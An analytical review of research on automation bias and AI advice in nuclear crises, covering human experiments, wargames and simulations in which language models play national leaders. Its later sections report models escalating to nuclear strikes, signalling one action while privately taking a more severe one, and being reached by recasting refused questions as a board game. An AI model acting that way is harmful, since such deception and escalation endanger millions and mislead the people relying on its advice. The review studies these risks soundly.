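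Participants changed their answer in 23 per cent of the rounds with advice. There were only two possible answers, so random advice should have contradicted them about half the time. If they changed their answer only when contradicted, they did so in slightly under half of the disagreements.

Horowitz and Kahn expected reliance on AI to rise and then fall as knowledge of AI increases. People who know nothing about AI may fear it, people who know a little may overrate it, and people who know a lot should see its limits. Psychologists call the overconfidence of beginners the Dunning–Kruger effect. The table gives the estimated chance that a participant changed an answer on an AI's advice.

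| Measure of AI background | At the lowest score | At the peak | At the highest score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (had heard or read about AI) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience (programming, use of AI applications) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| All three combined | 20% | 25% | 16% |

The evidence for the rise in reliance is stronger than for the fall, because very few participants knew much about AI. Only 25 of the 9,000 answered both quiz questions correctly. The 16 per cent for the combined measure appears to be the value of the fitted curve at a perfect score of 1, which nobody reached. At the highest recorded score, 0.86, the published coefficients give about 19 per cent, almost the same as for people with no background. Reliance does drop in the raw data after peaking near the average score, so the pattern is probably real but less pronounced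 than in the table.

Changing an answer isn't necessarily a mistake either. A participant who was wrong and took correct advice used the aid as intended, but the main measure counts him together with people who gave up a correct answer. An appendix separates the two, and it gives better evidence than the curve that knowledge of AI helps. Among people who had done badly during practice, the share of changes that corrected an error rather than introducing one rose from about 50 to nearly 70 per cent as their AI background increased.

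Participants who were better at the task also relied less on the AI. Those who got every practice round wrong changed their answers on an AI's advice more than 25 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for those who got every round right. Telling people that the AI had been extensively tested raised the rate by less than two percentage points. People followed a well-tested human more often than a well-tested AI, but preferred the AI when both were still in testing. They may assume that a program still in testing is better than a person still in training.

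### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, did the same task. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compares them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. The comparison focuses on the easier rounds, in which participants could check the AI's advice against the picture.

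| | Public | Cadets |
|---|---|---|
| Practice answers correct | 52% | 77% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Followed wrong AI advice, estimated for rounds in which the advice was wrong | 18.2% | 8.3% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice, as a share of all easier rounds with AI advice | 45.1% | 44.4% |

The cadets were less than half as likely to follow wrong advice. They changed their answers in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Whether the adviser was a person or a program made little difference. The young civilians responded about equally whether or not the adviser was described as well tested.

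Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain the difference, though they say they can't prove it. The civilians' practice scores were little better than guessing would have produced, so they had good reason to take advice. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for those scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI. However, the civilians came from nine countries and took the survey in 2022, when few people had used a chatbot. The cadets took it three years later, after many had probably seen one give made-up answers.

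The last row of the table is harder to interpret. Kahn and colleagues call a failure to follow correct advice "algorithm aversion", and conclude that people reject good advice far more often than they accept bad advice. But the totals they used, 1,592 rounds for the public and 516 for the cadets, are about as large as the number of all easier rounds with AI advice, so they seem to include rounds in which the participant had already answered correctly and the AI agreed, leaving nothing to change. They acknowledge that their measure can't fully separate distrust of the AI from confidence in one's own answer. The comparison of how often participants followed wrong advice is much more solid, since they could do so only by abandoning a correct answer.

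Both experiments tested only one kind of automation bias, acting on a wrong recommendation. People can also fail to act because the software raised no alarm. In the example of the mobile launchers, an officer might never look at a launcher that the software failed to flag.

The advice was also wrong half the time, far more often than that of any system an army would buy. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people make more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varies. Users of a good system have less reason to keep checking it. An officer whose warning software has been right for three years may therefore be more likely to accept a mistake than a cadet who has just started using an unreliable system.

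### What officers say they would trust

Some of the officers who would advise a president in a crisis have attended the US war colleges, which prepare experienced officers for senior posts. In October 2023, Paul Lushenko surveyed students at the Army and Naval War Colleges about AI in strategic decisions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko 2026) uses a conjoint experiment, in which respondents rate invented systems that differ in several features at once. This lets the researcher estimate how much each feature raises or lowers their trust.

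The officers trusted AI more when it served non-lethal purposes, was more precise and remained under some human control. They also trusted it more when its use balanced harm to civilians and soldiers against the success of the mission, and when it was subject to oversight, particularly international oversight. Rank made only a limited difference, which Lushenko attributes to a strong professional culture among senior officers. He says his findings contradict earlier claims that service members defer to machines uncritically.

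In Brookings' *Trust but verify*, Lushenko reports nearly 100 usable responses from a convenience sample, meaning officers he could reach rather than a cross-section of the force. Each officer rated nine scenarios, which produced more than 800 observations. The repeated ratings help to estimate how a feature changes an officer's trust, but they still come from only about 100 people.

Lushenko's questions are about strategy, but he expects the same attitudes to apply to tactics and campaign planning, since these officers have to connect all three. He also cites research showing that service members distinguish between AI on the battlefield and AI in the war room. An officer might accept software that identifies a tank but object to software that recommends a war plan, even if he wants both to be precise and under human control.

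What people say about trusting automation can be a poor guide to what they do. *Strangelove redux* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2019) describes an experiment with pilots who told researchers that they would not trust an automated engine-fire warning without corroborating evidence. In a simulator, they trusted the warning without any such evidence, then told the experimenters that there had been some. An officer who says in a survey that he would want corroboration might likewise trust an uncorroborated missile warning, and might later tell investigators about evidence that never existed.

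### Threats that nobody can call off

Governments may want to automate a nuclear launch to frighten an opponent, as well as to protect their ability to retaliate. A threat to use nuclear weapons against another nuclear power is hard to believe, because carrying it out would invite destruction in return. Fear of retaliation wouldn't stop a machine that launches under fixed conditions. A leader who switches it on is like a driver in a game of chicken who throws his steering wheel out of the window, because only the other driver can then swerve to avoid a crash.

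Schwartz and Horowitz tested this argument on British Members of Parliament and two samples of the British public in *Delegating Destruction* (2026), an earlier version of which was published in 2025 as *Out of the Loop Again*. Participants read about a future Russian invasion of Estonia in which Moscow threatens a nuclear attack on NATO countries that help Estonia. The researchers compared responses to automated and non-automated versions of the threat. They registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose a theory to fit the results.

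All three samples provided some evidence that automation made the threat more credible or effective, though Schwartz and Horowitz call the evidence "somewhat inconsistent". In their War on the Rocks summary, they stress that such a system would be extremely dangerous and that states may be tempted to build one anyway.

The MPs in the experiment were told about the automation in the text they read. A real British government would have to work out whether Russia had switched on such a system or was bluffing, and whether anyone could still switch it off. Russia would have trouble proving that the system was on, or that no one could stop it, without revealing how it worked. A government with those doubts would probably find the threat less frightening than the MPs did. The MPs also faced no pressure from allies, whereas in a real crisis Estonia would be asking for help.

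The study concerns automated launch, which is very different from software that sorts intelligence for a human. But it identifies a motive that could also affect ordinary decision support. A government might exaggerate how much it had delegated to machines to seem harder to stop. Its opponent would then prepare for a faster and less controllable enemy than it faced.

### Fifteen minutes as president

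Sharon Weiner and Moritz Kütt built a virtual-reality simulation called *The Nuclear Biscuit*, after the nickname for the card that carries the American president's launch codes. A participant plays the president as warning systems report missiles heading for the United States. The participant has 15 minutes to respond and can choose retaliatory strikes that would kill between 5 and 45 million people, according to *15 Minutes to Save the World*, from IFSH, the Hamburg peace research institute where Kütt works.

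According to Princeton's Program on Science and Global Security, Weiner and Kütt collected data from September to December 2021 through one experiment and two controlled observations. They recorded participants' actions and follow-up interviews. They deposited the transcripts in a public archive so other researchers can check their interpretations (Weiner and Kütt 2025, *Nuclear Biscuit*).

In a Guardian article, which ISPR reposted as *'15 minutes to save the world'*, Kütt said that the great majority of participants had retaliated with one of the three strike options and that "only very few decided not to respond". Weiner said people felt they were deciding under uncertainty. The two researchers concluded that a president facing an incoming strike might not weigh costs and consequences the way US nuclear policy assumes.

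The way the options were presented may have contributed to this result. According to Arithmetic of Compassion's *Charting a Path Beyond Nuclear Weapons*, many people choose not to launch when "no launch" is explicitly listed as an option, but most choose some form of retaliation when it isn't, even if they are deeply uneasy about it. Participants in *The Nuclear Biscuit* could decline to respond, but all three options they were given were strikes.

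Weiner and Kütt studied presidents, but this menu effect also matters when a program drafts the courses of action. As a simple remedy, a government could require every list, whether an officer or a program wrote it, to include "do nothing yet" and describe it in as much detail as the strikes.

Weiner and Kütt also took the simulation to Congress. IFSH's *Virtual Reality Project "Nuclear Biscuit" on Capitol Hill* reports that representatives of both parties and more than 30 senior staff members tried it over four days. These participants are closer to power than most volunteers, but the demonstration was also a form of persuasion, because Weiner and Kütt wanted them to feel how little time a president has.

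### Teams that doubt their command systems

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) studied what leaders might do if they feared that a cyberattack could block their nuclear orders. They ran a wargame with 580 players, who worked in teams as the senior advisers of an invented country in a crisis with a nuclear-armed rival. Some teams learned that their own nuclear command system was vulnerable to cyberattack, some had a cyber weapon that could disable the rival's system, and others had both or neither.

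Schneider and colleagues tested whether uncertainty about technology would frighten teams into striking first or make them more careful, and whether certainty would be more dangerous because it would encourage teams to attack the rival's nuclear forces. They found that fear of cyber vulnerabilities gave teams no immediate incentive to use nuclear weapons first. Teams' overconfidence in their own cyber weapons was a greater danger, because it encouraged them to attack the rival's nuclear forces.

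By contrast, teams that doubted their command system were more inclined to delegate launch authority in advance or to automate it, as the theory of predelegation predicts. *Never Give Artificial Intelligence the Nuclear Codes*, published by Reader Supported News, reports that Schneider was most unsettled by how regularly players wanted to automate nuclear launch completely. Other players delegated the decision to officers at missile sites.

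These players had little time and did not have to make their idea work. They rarely said how an algorithm would decide that a nuclear counterstrike was justified, or whether anyone could build it before the crisis ended. If a real cabinet proposed the same thing, engineers would tell it that they could not build the system in time. The players' wish to automate still matters, because a government that wants automation during one crisis has years to build it before the next.

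The game concerned cyberattacks rather than AI, so it can't show that decision-support software would have the same effects. The finding about overconfidence may well apply to AI, though, because a team that believes its software can find every enemy launcher is in much the same position as a team that believes its cyber weapon will work. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that far too much writing on cyber operations and nuclear weapons relies on unfounded hypotheses about how decision-makers would respond. Most writing on AI has the same problem, so evidence from 580 players is a considerable improvement.

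### Machines on both sides

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, 2020) describes a RAND wargame of a crisis in which both sides had autonomous systems. Deterrence has traditionally depended on people understanding other people. According to the summary of RAND's findings in DefenceTalk's *Future of War*, it would now also depend on people interpreting the behaviour of the other side's machines, and on machines interpreting both people and each other.

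Wong and colleagues argue that escalation could depend on how each side divides decisions between people and machines, and on whether it puts people or unmanned vehicles in harm's way. Suppose one navy sends unmanned boats that only an admiral can order to fire, while the other sends crewed ships whose defences fire automatically. The first navy can lose a boat and take a day to decide how to respond, while the second has sailors at risk and ships that could fire before anyone notices a mistake. If the navies don't know how each other's systems work, the admiral may mistake an automatic shot for a deliberate one.

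To show resolve, players in the RAND game changed how much autonomy their systems had, and the speed of the systems led to inadvertent escalation. This is the most direct support in any of these studies for the fear that machine speed causes war, but it comes from a single exploratory game, and Wong and colleagues recommended more games with other scenarios. The people who run a tabletop game also decide what the machines do and how fast. If they assume that autonomous systems will react before anyone can intervene, the players will experience escalation at machine speed whether or not real systems would behave that way.

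In a later set of games, however, a rival's level of AI integration had no observable effect on players' strategy. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes these crisis simulations, which were run in early 2023 as a randomised controlled trial. The organisers varied how far a rival great power had integrated AI into its forces, and the players did not know the level for certain. Players tended to combine diplomacy, economic pressure and other instruments whatever the rival's AI could do.

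This result is only partly reassuring. The games tested whether reading that a rival has advanced AI changes players' strategy. The players still debated at human speed around a table, and none of their information passed through the software, so the games provide little evidence about what happens when AI shapes the information players see. A small trial can also miss a modest effect.

Scholars at the Carnegie Endowment (2024) designed a hypothetical crisis in which China blockades Taiwan and asked how an AI adviser might affect the US National Security Council, the president's main forum for such decisions. They thought an AI was unlikely to replace the council's members, and that its effects might be greater if the United States knew that its adversaries had similar advisers. Chivvis (2024), in *Is AI the Future of National Security?*, names speed, perception and groupthink as the main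 concerns.

An AI adviser could reduce groupthink or make it worse. It has no career to protect, so it might raise an objection that an assistant secretary would keep to himself. But if the president respects it, the other advisers may hesitate to contradict it. It might also slow the council down if members kept asking where its figures came from. Carnegie's exercise had no comparison group without an AI, so it is useful for finding such possibilities but can't show which are likely.

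At George Mason University, one council of people and another of AI worked through a crisis in the Taiwan Strait. The National Security Institute's *Artificial Instinct* (2024) reports that the people consistently escalated and signalled that they were willing to confront China directly. The AI played defensively and tried to keep the confrontation limited. The people's priorities also shifted during the game from immediate provocations to larger strategic concerns, while the AI's barely changed. One game can't establish that people are generally more aggressive than software, but it does show that people can't be relied on to be cautious either. Other researchers have compared experts with language models on a larger scale.

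### Exercises since 2025

Recent exercises have included people with real responsibilities. In July 2026, members and staff of two US House committees took part in a CSIS game about Taiwan, where they weighed responses to simulated AI-backed Chinese cyberattacks on American infrastructure (Defense One, *Lawmakers get taste of AI-enabled cyberattacks in China-Taiwan war game*, 2026). *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a series of RAND exercises set just after the arrival of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual tasks. Participants faced what RAND calls a robot insurgency. Their priorities were rapid analysis of AI and cyber threats, more resilient infrastructure, and a detailed response plan prepared before the crisis.

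These priorities are sensible, but the exercises served mainly to familiarise people with a problem. An article in War on the Rocks distinguishes games for teaching or exploration from "analytic wargames", which are designed like scientific experiments: they control their variables, test specific hypotheses and run often enough for meaningful statistical analysis. By that standard, the games of Schneider and colleagues and of CSIS come closest to being analytic, while the Carnegie and RAND exercises are exploratory. The article also recommends including AI systems in the games to reflect their current role in real decisions. Most of the games described here would have been more informative if players had received their intelligence through working software that was sometimes wrong.

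### Deference, expertise and speed

Whether people defer to AI seems to depend a good deal on whether they can judge its advice for themselves. In the aircraft experiments, skilled participants deferred less often, and cadets gave less weight to an adviser that was still in testing. This offers limited reassurance about a nuclear crisis, because a minister trying to judge a rival's intentions has nothing like the guide that cadets could use to check the shape of an aircraft's wing.

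Even a low error rate adds up over many recommendations. If an officer accepts 8.3 per cent of wrong recommendations, as the cadets did, and receives twenty wrong ones during a war, he has about an 82 per cent chance of accepting at least one. If a second officer with the same error rate must also approve each one, and the two judge independently, the chance that both approve at least one of the same wrong recommendations falls to about 13 per cent. In practice the second officer would often see the same screen and know that the first had already approved, so the true figure would lie between the two. The calculation also assumes that officers in a war perform as well as cadets in a twelve-minute survey.

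The effect of expertise is less clear. Cadets did better than civilians, but the studies don't establish how much of the difference came from military training. Lushenko found little difference between ranks in what officers say about trust. None of these studies gave the same wrong advice to captains, colonels and generals and compared what they did. If AI moved approval for a strike from a general to a major, we could not tell from these studies which of the two the software would mislead more easily.

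None of these studies isolated the effect of speed, either. Horowitz and Kahn gave participants ten seconds in some rounds and seven in others, and people relied on the AI about 3.5 percentage points more in the seven-second rounds. But those rounds also hid more of the aircraft, so the shorter time may not have caused the increase. Players in RAND's game escalated when machines acted quickly, but the game assumed that machines would be quick. A better test would give some participants playing the president in *The Nuclear Biscuit* fifteen minutes and others an hour, with the same warning and options, and see whether the second group launched less often. A third group could have an hour in which software kept adding alarming scenarios, which would begin to show whether extra time helps if people spend it reading those scenarios.

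### Volunteers and heads of state

A head of government would enter a crisis with experience that no volunteer has. He may have met the opposing leader, argued with his own generals over the budget, and learned which intelligence chief exaggerates. He would have all of this to weigh against an AI's forecast. A volunteer who has just put on a headset has almost nothing to weigh against what he sees on the screen, so experiments probably overstate how much the display would influence an experienced leader. They may be quite accurate for a new president in his first month.

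Real stakes could change behaviour in either direction. A participant may order a strike because it makes the simulation more interesting, or because he imagines that a president would, yet refuse if millions would actually die. Someone who calmly declines to respond in a laboratory might lash out if he believed that his family had ten minutes to live. The cadets earned bonus points worth 0.1 per cent of their course for completing the survey. That was a reasonable incentive for identifying aircraft, but researchers cannot use the survey to learn how fear affects decisions.

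Participants in a study of nuclear crises also expect missiles, but the officers of 1979 and 1980 had good reason to think that their alarms were false. An experiment in which alarms were as rare as in real life would need volunteers to watch an empty screen for months. Most researchers therefore begin with an emergency, and their results apply better to the middle of a regional war than to an ordinary shift at a warning centre. Even then, a simulated crisis usually lasts minutes or a day, whereas a staff that uses the same software for two weeks may come to depend on it, or may learn that it always gives false alarms about one particular missile brigade.

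Averages are most useful for decisions that many people make. An army that trains thousands of officers can act on a finding that one group follows wrong advice 8 per cent of the time and another 18 per cent. But only one person at a time holds the American president's authority to launch nuclear weapons. A finding that most people in a virtual-reality headset chose to retaliate does not show whether that person would retaliate or wait.

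## Simulations in which language models decide

Researchers can run a language model through the same simulated crisis hundreds of times and change one sentence between runs, which they can't do with human leaders. Since 2024, several groups have had models play national leaders or their advisers, usually in crises that could turn nuclear.

### The first experiments

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) ran games in which copies of one model played eight countries for 14 simulated days. Elbaum and Panter (2025), who reran part of the experiment in *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, describe the setup. Each country had its own history and aims, and each day it chose actions from a list of 27 that included peace talks and nuclear attack. A model then summarised the state of the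 world, and the countries used the summary to plan the next day. Each game began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no particular crisis. Rivera and colleagues tested five models, including OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 2.0.

All five models escalated early on, and none had de-escalated by the end. The escalation was sudden and unpredictable, and sometimes went as far as nuclear use. GPT-4-Base was the worst, and was the only one of the five whose developers had not trained it on human feedback. In that training, people score a model's answers, and the developers adjust the model to give more of the answers that score well.

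*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared models with national security experts in a two-move wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The game offered 21 actions, none of them nuclear, and the models and experts agreed on about half. The differences depended partly on the model and partly on whether the researchers asked it to write out a discussion among the players or only to state the team's decision. When a model wrote a discussion, the imaginary players barely responded to each other. The models also failed to reproduce the effect of players' backgrounds and preferences, so a staff that asked one model to imitate a whole cabinet would probably hear less disagreement than in a real one.

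Researchers have since tested newer models, but mostly in different games, so their results can't show whether models in general have become more or less likely to escalate since 2024.

### Payne's tournament

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash play one another in pairs as leaders of two invented nuclear powers. Each pair played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns. One state had more nuclear warheads and the other had a much larger army, roughly like the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960.

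In each turn, a model assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's next action, publicly signaled what it intended to do and privately chose an action, which could differ from the signal. Both sides chose at the same time. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the opponent's capital and cities. Models saw a description of each action but not its rank.

The side that took the more severe action gained territory, and a side that gained enough won outright. Payne also added accidents. When a model chose any action at the nuclear level, even a signal, there was a 5 to 15 per cent chance that the game would replace it with an action one to three steps more severe. Only the side whose action was replaced learned that it was an accident.

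The table shows how often each model's actions reached each of four levels. It covers 14 appearances per model, because a game that a model plays against itself counts as two.

| | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use or higher | Strategic nuclear threat or higher | Strategic nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
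| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

The last column's figure of 14 per cent for GPT-5.2 is misleading because it represents two games in which the model did not choose strategic nuclear war. It chose a final warning in one and several tactical strikes in the other, and accidents turned both into attacks on cities. Only Gemini deliberately chose strategic war, and it did so once, on the fourth turn of a scenario in which it had been told that the side that hesitated would be annihilated.

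No model chose any of the eight actions that involved a concession or a withdrawal. The mildest action any model chose was a return to pre-crisis positions, which accounted for about 7 per cent of choices. Opponents de-escalated after only a quarter of the 268 nuclear threats and strikes.

The public signals were least reliable at high levels of conflict, when they mattered most. At low levels, Claude did what it had announced 84 per cent of the time. At the level of nuclear demonstrations and above, 70 per cent of its actions were more severe than it had announced. Accidents, which happened in 18 of the 21 games, added to the confusion. Models could have told their opponents that an action was unintended, but none did, and they generally mistook their opponents' accidents for deliberate aggression.

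### What the 95 per cent measures

*Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*, a statement from Payne's university, King's College London, gives the study's best-known figure, that models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of games. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* specifies that at least one model used such a weapon in 20 of 21 matches. Elsewhere, Payne gives the same percentage for games in which both sides made nuclear signals, so the two figures are easy to confuse.

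Some of the 20 games may not have included a nuclear explosion. Payne counts every action at or above "limited nuclear use" on his scale, and two of the actions above that level are threats. One threatens the opponent's cities and demands surrender, and the other is a final warning before a strategic strike. In one game, Claude justified the first threat as "staying below actual nuclear use". Payne mentions three occasions when a state made a strategic threat although nobody had crossed the tactical threshold. If those came in three separate games in which no one later used a nuclear weapon, the number of games with an explosion would fall to 17, or 81 per cent of all games.

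The figure also counts games rather than decisions. According to a forum post, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, even the most aggressive model's actions reached the tactical level or higher at most 11 per cent of the time. The two figures are compatible because an average game contained about 31 decisions. If each decision had an independent 9 per cent chance of reaching that level, about 95 per cent of games would include at least one that did. The decisions weren't independent, but the calculation shows how a fairly uncommon choice can appear in nearly every game.

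Counting by game is reasonable because a real crisis also involves many decisions, and a single nuclear strike would be a catastrophe. But "95 per cent of games" does not mean that a model would recommend using a nuclear weapon 95 per cent of the times it was asked for advice.

### Deadlines

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline, although play stopped after 40 turns. The other twelve had a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, after which the side with more territory won. Claude won all six of its open-ended games against other models but only two of six with a deadline. GPT-5.2 lost all four of its open-ended games and won six of eight with a deadline.

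GPT-5.2's behaviour changed even more than its results. It reached the tactical nuclear level in one of six appearances without a deadline and in all eight with one. In a contest over mineral deposits, it was behind on the last turn and reasoned that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but that "the alternative is certain strategic defeat". It used a tactical weapon and won. Gemini had learned to predict restraint from GPT-5.2, and in two games it dismissed warnings of an attack just before the attack came.

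The deadline may not have caused all of this, because the scenarios with deadlines were also more frightening. In one, whoever struck first would probably survive. In another, all options had to be considered because defeat would destroy the nation. Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the deadline from the rest of the scenario. In support of his explanation, he mentions that GPT-5.2 held back in early rounds of the first-strike scenario without an enforced deadline. A cleaner test would run every scenario with and without a deadline.

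A staff officer asking a model for advice in a real crisis would often have a deadline to put in the prompt. If Payne is right, a safety test without a deadline could make a model look much more restrained than it would be in use.

### Nine countries, four languages

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues asked models for advice instead of having them play against each other. International relations experts wrote 151 scenarios, half of them about escalation. Eight American and Chinese models answered each version of each scenario five times, giving about 380,000 answers. In the escalation scenarios, a model had to recommend one of five responses: no escalation, a conventional threat, conventional force, a nuclear threat or nuclear force. Some of the researchers work for Scale AI, which developed the military model Defense Llama, and so have a commercial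 interest in the subject, but the team published the scenarios and answers for others to check.

Every model recommended nuclear use in less than 2 per cent of its answers. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8 to 22 per cent. A model that picked at random would have chosen one of these two options 40 per cent of the time, so all eight models avoided them to some degree. Gemini recommended both no escalation (58 per cent) and nuclear use (1.9 per cent) more often than any other model, a pattern that an average of its answers would hide.

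The share of nuclear threats and strikes depended heavily on which state the model was advising. Averaged over all models, it was 31 per cent for North Korea, 20 per cent for Pakistan and 10 per cent for the United States. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, since some states do threaten nuclear use earlier than others. But if an American analyst asked a model what North Korea would do next, the same tendency could make the forecast more alarming. Elbaum and Panter describe an earlier benchmark, by much the same group but not focused on nuclear weapons, in which models were most aggressive when acting for the United States or Britain. Whether naming a particular country makes models more or less aggressive therefore depends on the subject.

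Adding pressure to the wording had a smaller effect. The share of nuclear recommendations rose significantly for three of the eight models, by 4 to 8 percentage points, when added sentences said the state's survival was at risk and raised the possibility of a strategic nuclear strike.

Models also gave inconsistent answers when a question was repeated. When Jensen and colleagues asked a model the same escalation question five times, all five answers matched in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. The researchers had used a setting that makes answers vary considerably, and a military user might choose a steadier one. But consistency alone wouldn't make the advice safer, since Gemini was the most consistent model in these scenarios and also recommended nuclear use most often.

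Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, varied the language and kept the country the same. He gave nine models the last round of a board game in which one state had nuclear weapons and its opponent could not retaliate. The prompt said that the state's leaders expected to win and did not mention civilians or moral considerations. Each model played each version 30 times.

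Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched in 40 per cent of runs in English, but in none in Japanese, when its side was already certain to win. Its launch rate fell from 93 per cent in English to 17 per cent in Japanese when the two sides were level, but barely changed when launching was the only way to win. Gemini Pro 3.1's launch rate fell from 53 per cent in English to 13 per cent in Japanese when its side was already winning. Five other models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language.

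Touchent then varied the language of the reasoning separately from the language of the prompt. Given an English prompt, Claude Sonnet launched in 93 per cent of runs when told to reason in English and in 37 per cent when told to reason in Japanese. He suggests that Japanese writing carries stronger associations with the victims of nuclear weapons, which is plausible, but he couldn't inspect the training data. Claude did write about "moral cost" in Japanese, though the prompt didn't mention it. In English, it launched in 1 of the 13 winning-position runs in which it used moral vocabulary and in 11 of the 17 in which it didn't.

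Switching language would be a poor safeguard. In the winning position, Claude Sonnet's launch rate fell from 40 per cent in English to zero in French, while Gemini Pro's rose from 53 to 100 per cent. English-speaking and French-speaking staffs could ask the same model the same question and get different advice, and which staff was more likely to be advised to launch could depend on the model.

GPT-5.2 took part in all three of these studies, and its results show how much depends on the set-up.

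| Study | Task for GPT-5.2 | Nuclear choices |
|---|---|---|
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state against a nuclear rival | Reached the tactical level in 1 of 6 appearances |
| Payne, with deadline | The same, with 12 to 20 turns to win | Reached the tactical level in 8 of 8 appearances |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real state | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
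| Touchent, in English | Advise a state that wants to win and faces no retaliation | Launched in all 90 runs |

### Making models escalate less

Elbaum and Panter used this sensitivity to reduce escalation. They reran the version of Rivera and colleagues' game that begins without a crisis, using Mistral-7B, a small model whose developers had done little to make it safe. They ran the game ten times for each change they tested. Each action had a score, from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear escalation.

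They first lowered the temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model picks its next word. The average escalation score fell from 6.37 at a temperature of 1 to 3.96 at 0.5 and 3.33 at 0.01, and the results varied less from run to run.

They also tried adding fewer than 50 words to the 1,800-word prompt. A summary of research on escalation lowered the average score by only 8 per cent. Telling the model to write private thoughts about balancing its aims against the risk of unwanted reactions lowered it by 28 per cent, and telling it to write about ways to de-escalate lowered it by 57 per cent. With the last instruction, the model took no nuclear actions, though these had made up only about one in 400 actions before.

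Scores still rose over the 14 days with every method, and Elbaum and Panter tested only one model. They chose it as a hard case because they expected better-trained models to be easier to restrain, which may be wrong for some models. When Touchent told Claude Sonnet to reason in English, an instruction that seems harmless, its launch rate in the winning position rose from 40 to 93 per cent. A staff would have to test each added instruction on the model it uses, and again after an update.

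A user could also make a model more aggressive with the same methods, perhaps without meaning to. An officer who adds "consider how to restore deterrence quickly" to the prompt may get a different list of options from a colleague who adds "consider how to calm the situation". Elbaum and Panter don't think the aim should be to remove every escalatory recommendation, because some escalation serves a government's purposes. Their experiment didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals. In Payne's open-ended games, GPT-5.2 was the most restrained model, and opponents repeatedly took advantage of it.

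### How far to trust the games

Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, object that wargames exist to study human judgement, so a game between language models provides data only about language models. This objection is a good reason not to use Payne's results to predict how presidents would behave. It matters less for predicting what advice language models might give.

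They also expect models to escalate because the classic texts on strategy are about threats and resolve, and because governments exaggerate in public how ready they are to use nuclear weapons. Officials express their doubts in private, so models can't learn from them. This explanation fits GPT-4-Base, which had learned from text without feedback training and escalated most. Payne thinks feedback training made GPT-5.2 restrained until a deadline overcame the restraint. Panda and Reddie describe him as suggesting nearly the opposite, that feedback training makes models escalate.

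The rules of the games also encouraged escalation. In Payne's game, the milder action lost territory and no rule allowed the crisis to end in a settlement, so a side gained little by conceding. Threats against cities gained little ground until one side had reached the tactical nuclear level, which rewarded whoever reached that level first. A state that launched a full nuclear attack alone could win, because mutual destruction counted only if both sides launched in the same turn. In Touchent's game, launching was the best move, and it is surprising that some models declined to do it. Jensen and colleagues offered no reward for winning, and their models almost never recommended nuclear use, though their study differed in many other ways.

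Touchent's results are relevant despite the rewards for winning, because a staff may well tell a model to find a way to win without stating the obvious limits, as he did. A human planner would rule out killing millions of people to secure a victory that was already assured, but most of the models he tested did not. Panda and Reddie's worry about stylised settings also applies here, because Touchent presented the decision as a board game after several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike. Refusals were rare in the benchmark, which used realistic scenarios and didn't disguise the decision as a game.

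Accidents in Payne's game could only make things worse, which the forum post criticises. Real accidents can also reduce violence, as when a missile fails to launch. The post also notes that accidents produced two of the game's three strategic wars. But an accident could end a game in strategic war only if a model had already chosen an extreme action.

The small number of games and runs is a more serious weakness. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its twelve games against other models, all six would have been in the deadline games about 3 per cent of the time, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Some figures in Payne's preprint are also inconsistent. A table lists eight comeback victories in 21 games, while a later passage gives twelve and calls them 35 per cent. Touchent's 30 runs are enough to establish a fall from 93 to 17 per cent, but no launches in 30 runs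 is still compatible with a true launch rate of nearly 10 per cent. The benchmark has far more answers, but two people wrote all its scenarios, and no human experts answered them for comparison. No humans played Payne's game either, so it is unknown whether a cabinet would have done better than the models.

Newer versions have replaced the models Payne tested, as he expected they soon would, so his percentages shouldn't be used to judge current models. The dependence on wording, role and setting is more likely to last, since researchers found it in models from both 2024 and 2026. An army might also keep using an approved model for some time after its developer has replaced it.

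### From a model that leads to a leader who takes advice

In Payne's game, a model's choice took effect immediately and shaped the next turn. If a government used the same model as an adviser, several things would come between its output and an order.

Suppose a military staff sees an opponent's launchers leave their garrison and asks a language model for options. The officer who writes the prompt decides whether the model should advise a president or play one, whether to mention a deadline, and whether the aim is to win or to keep the war small. These choices could change the answer more than switching models would.

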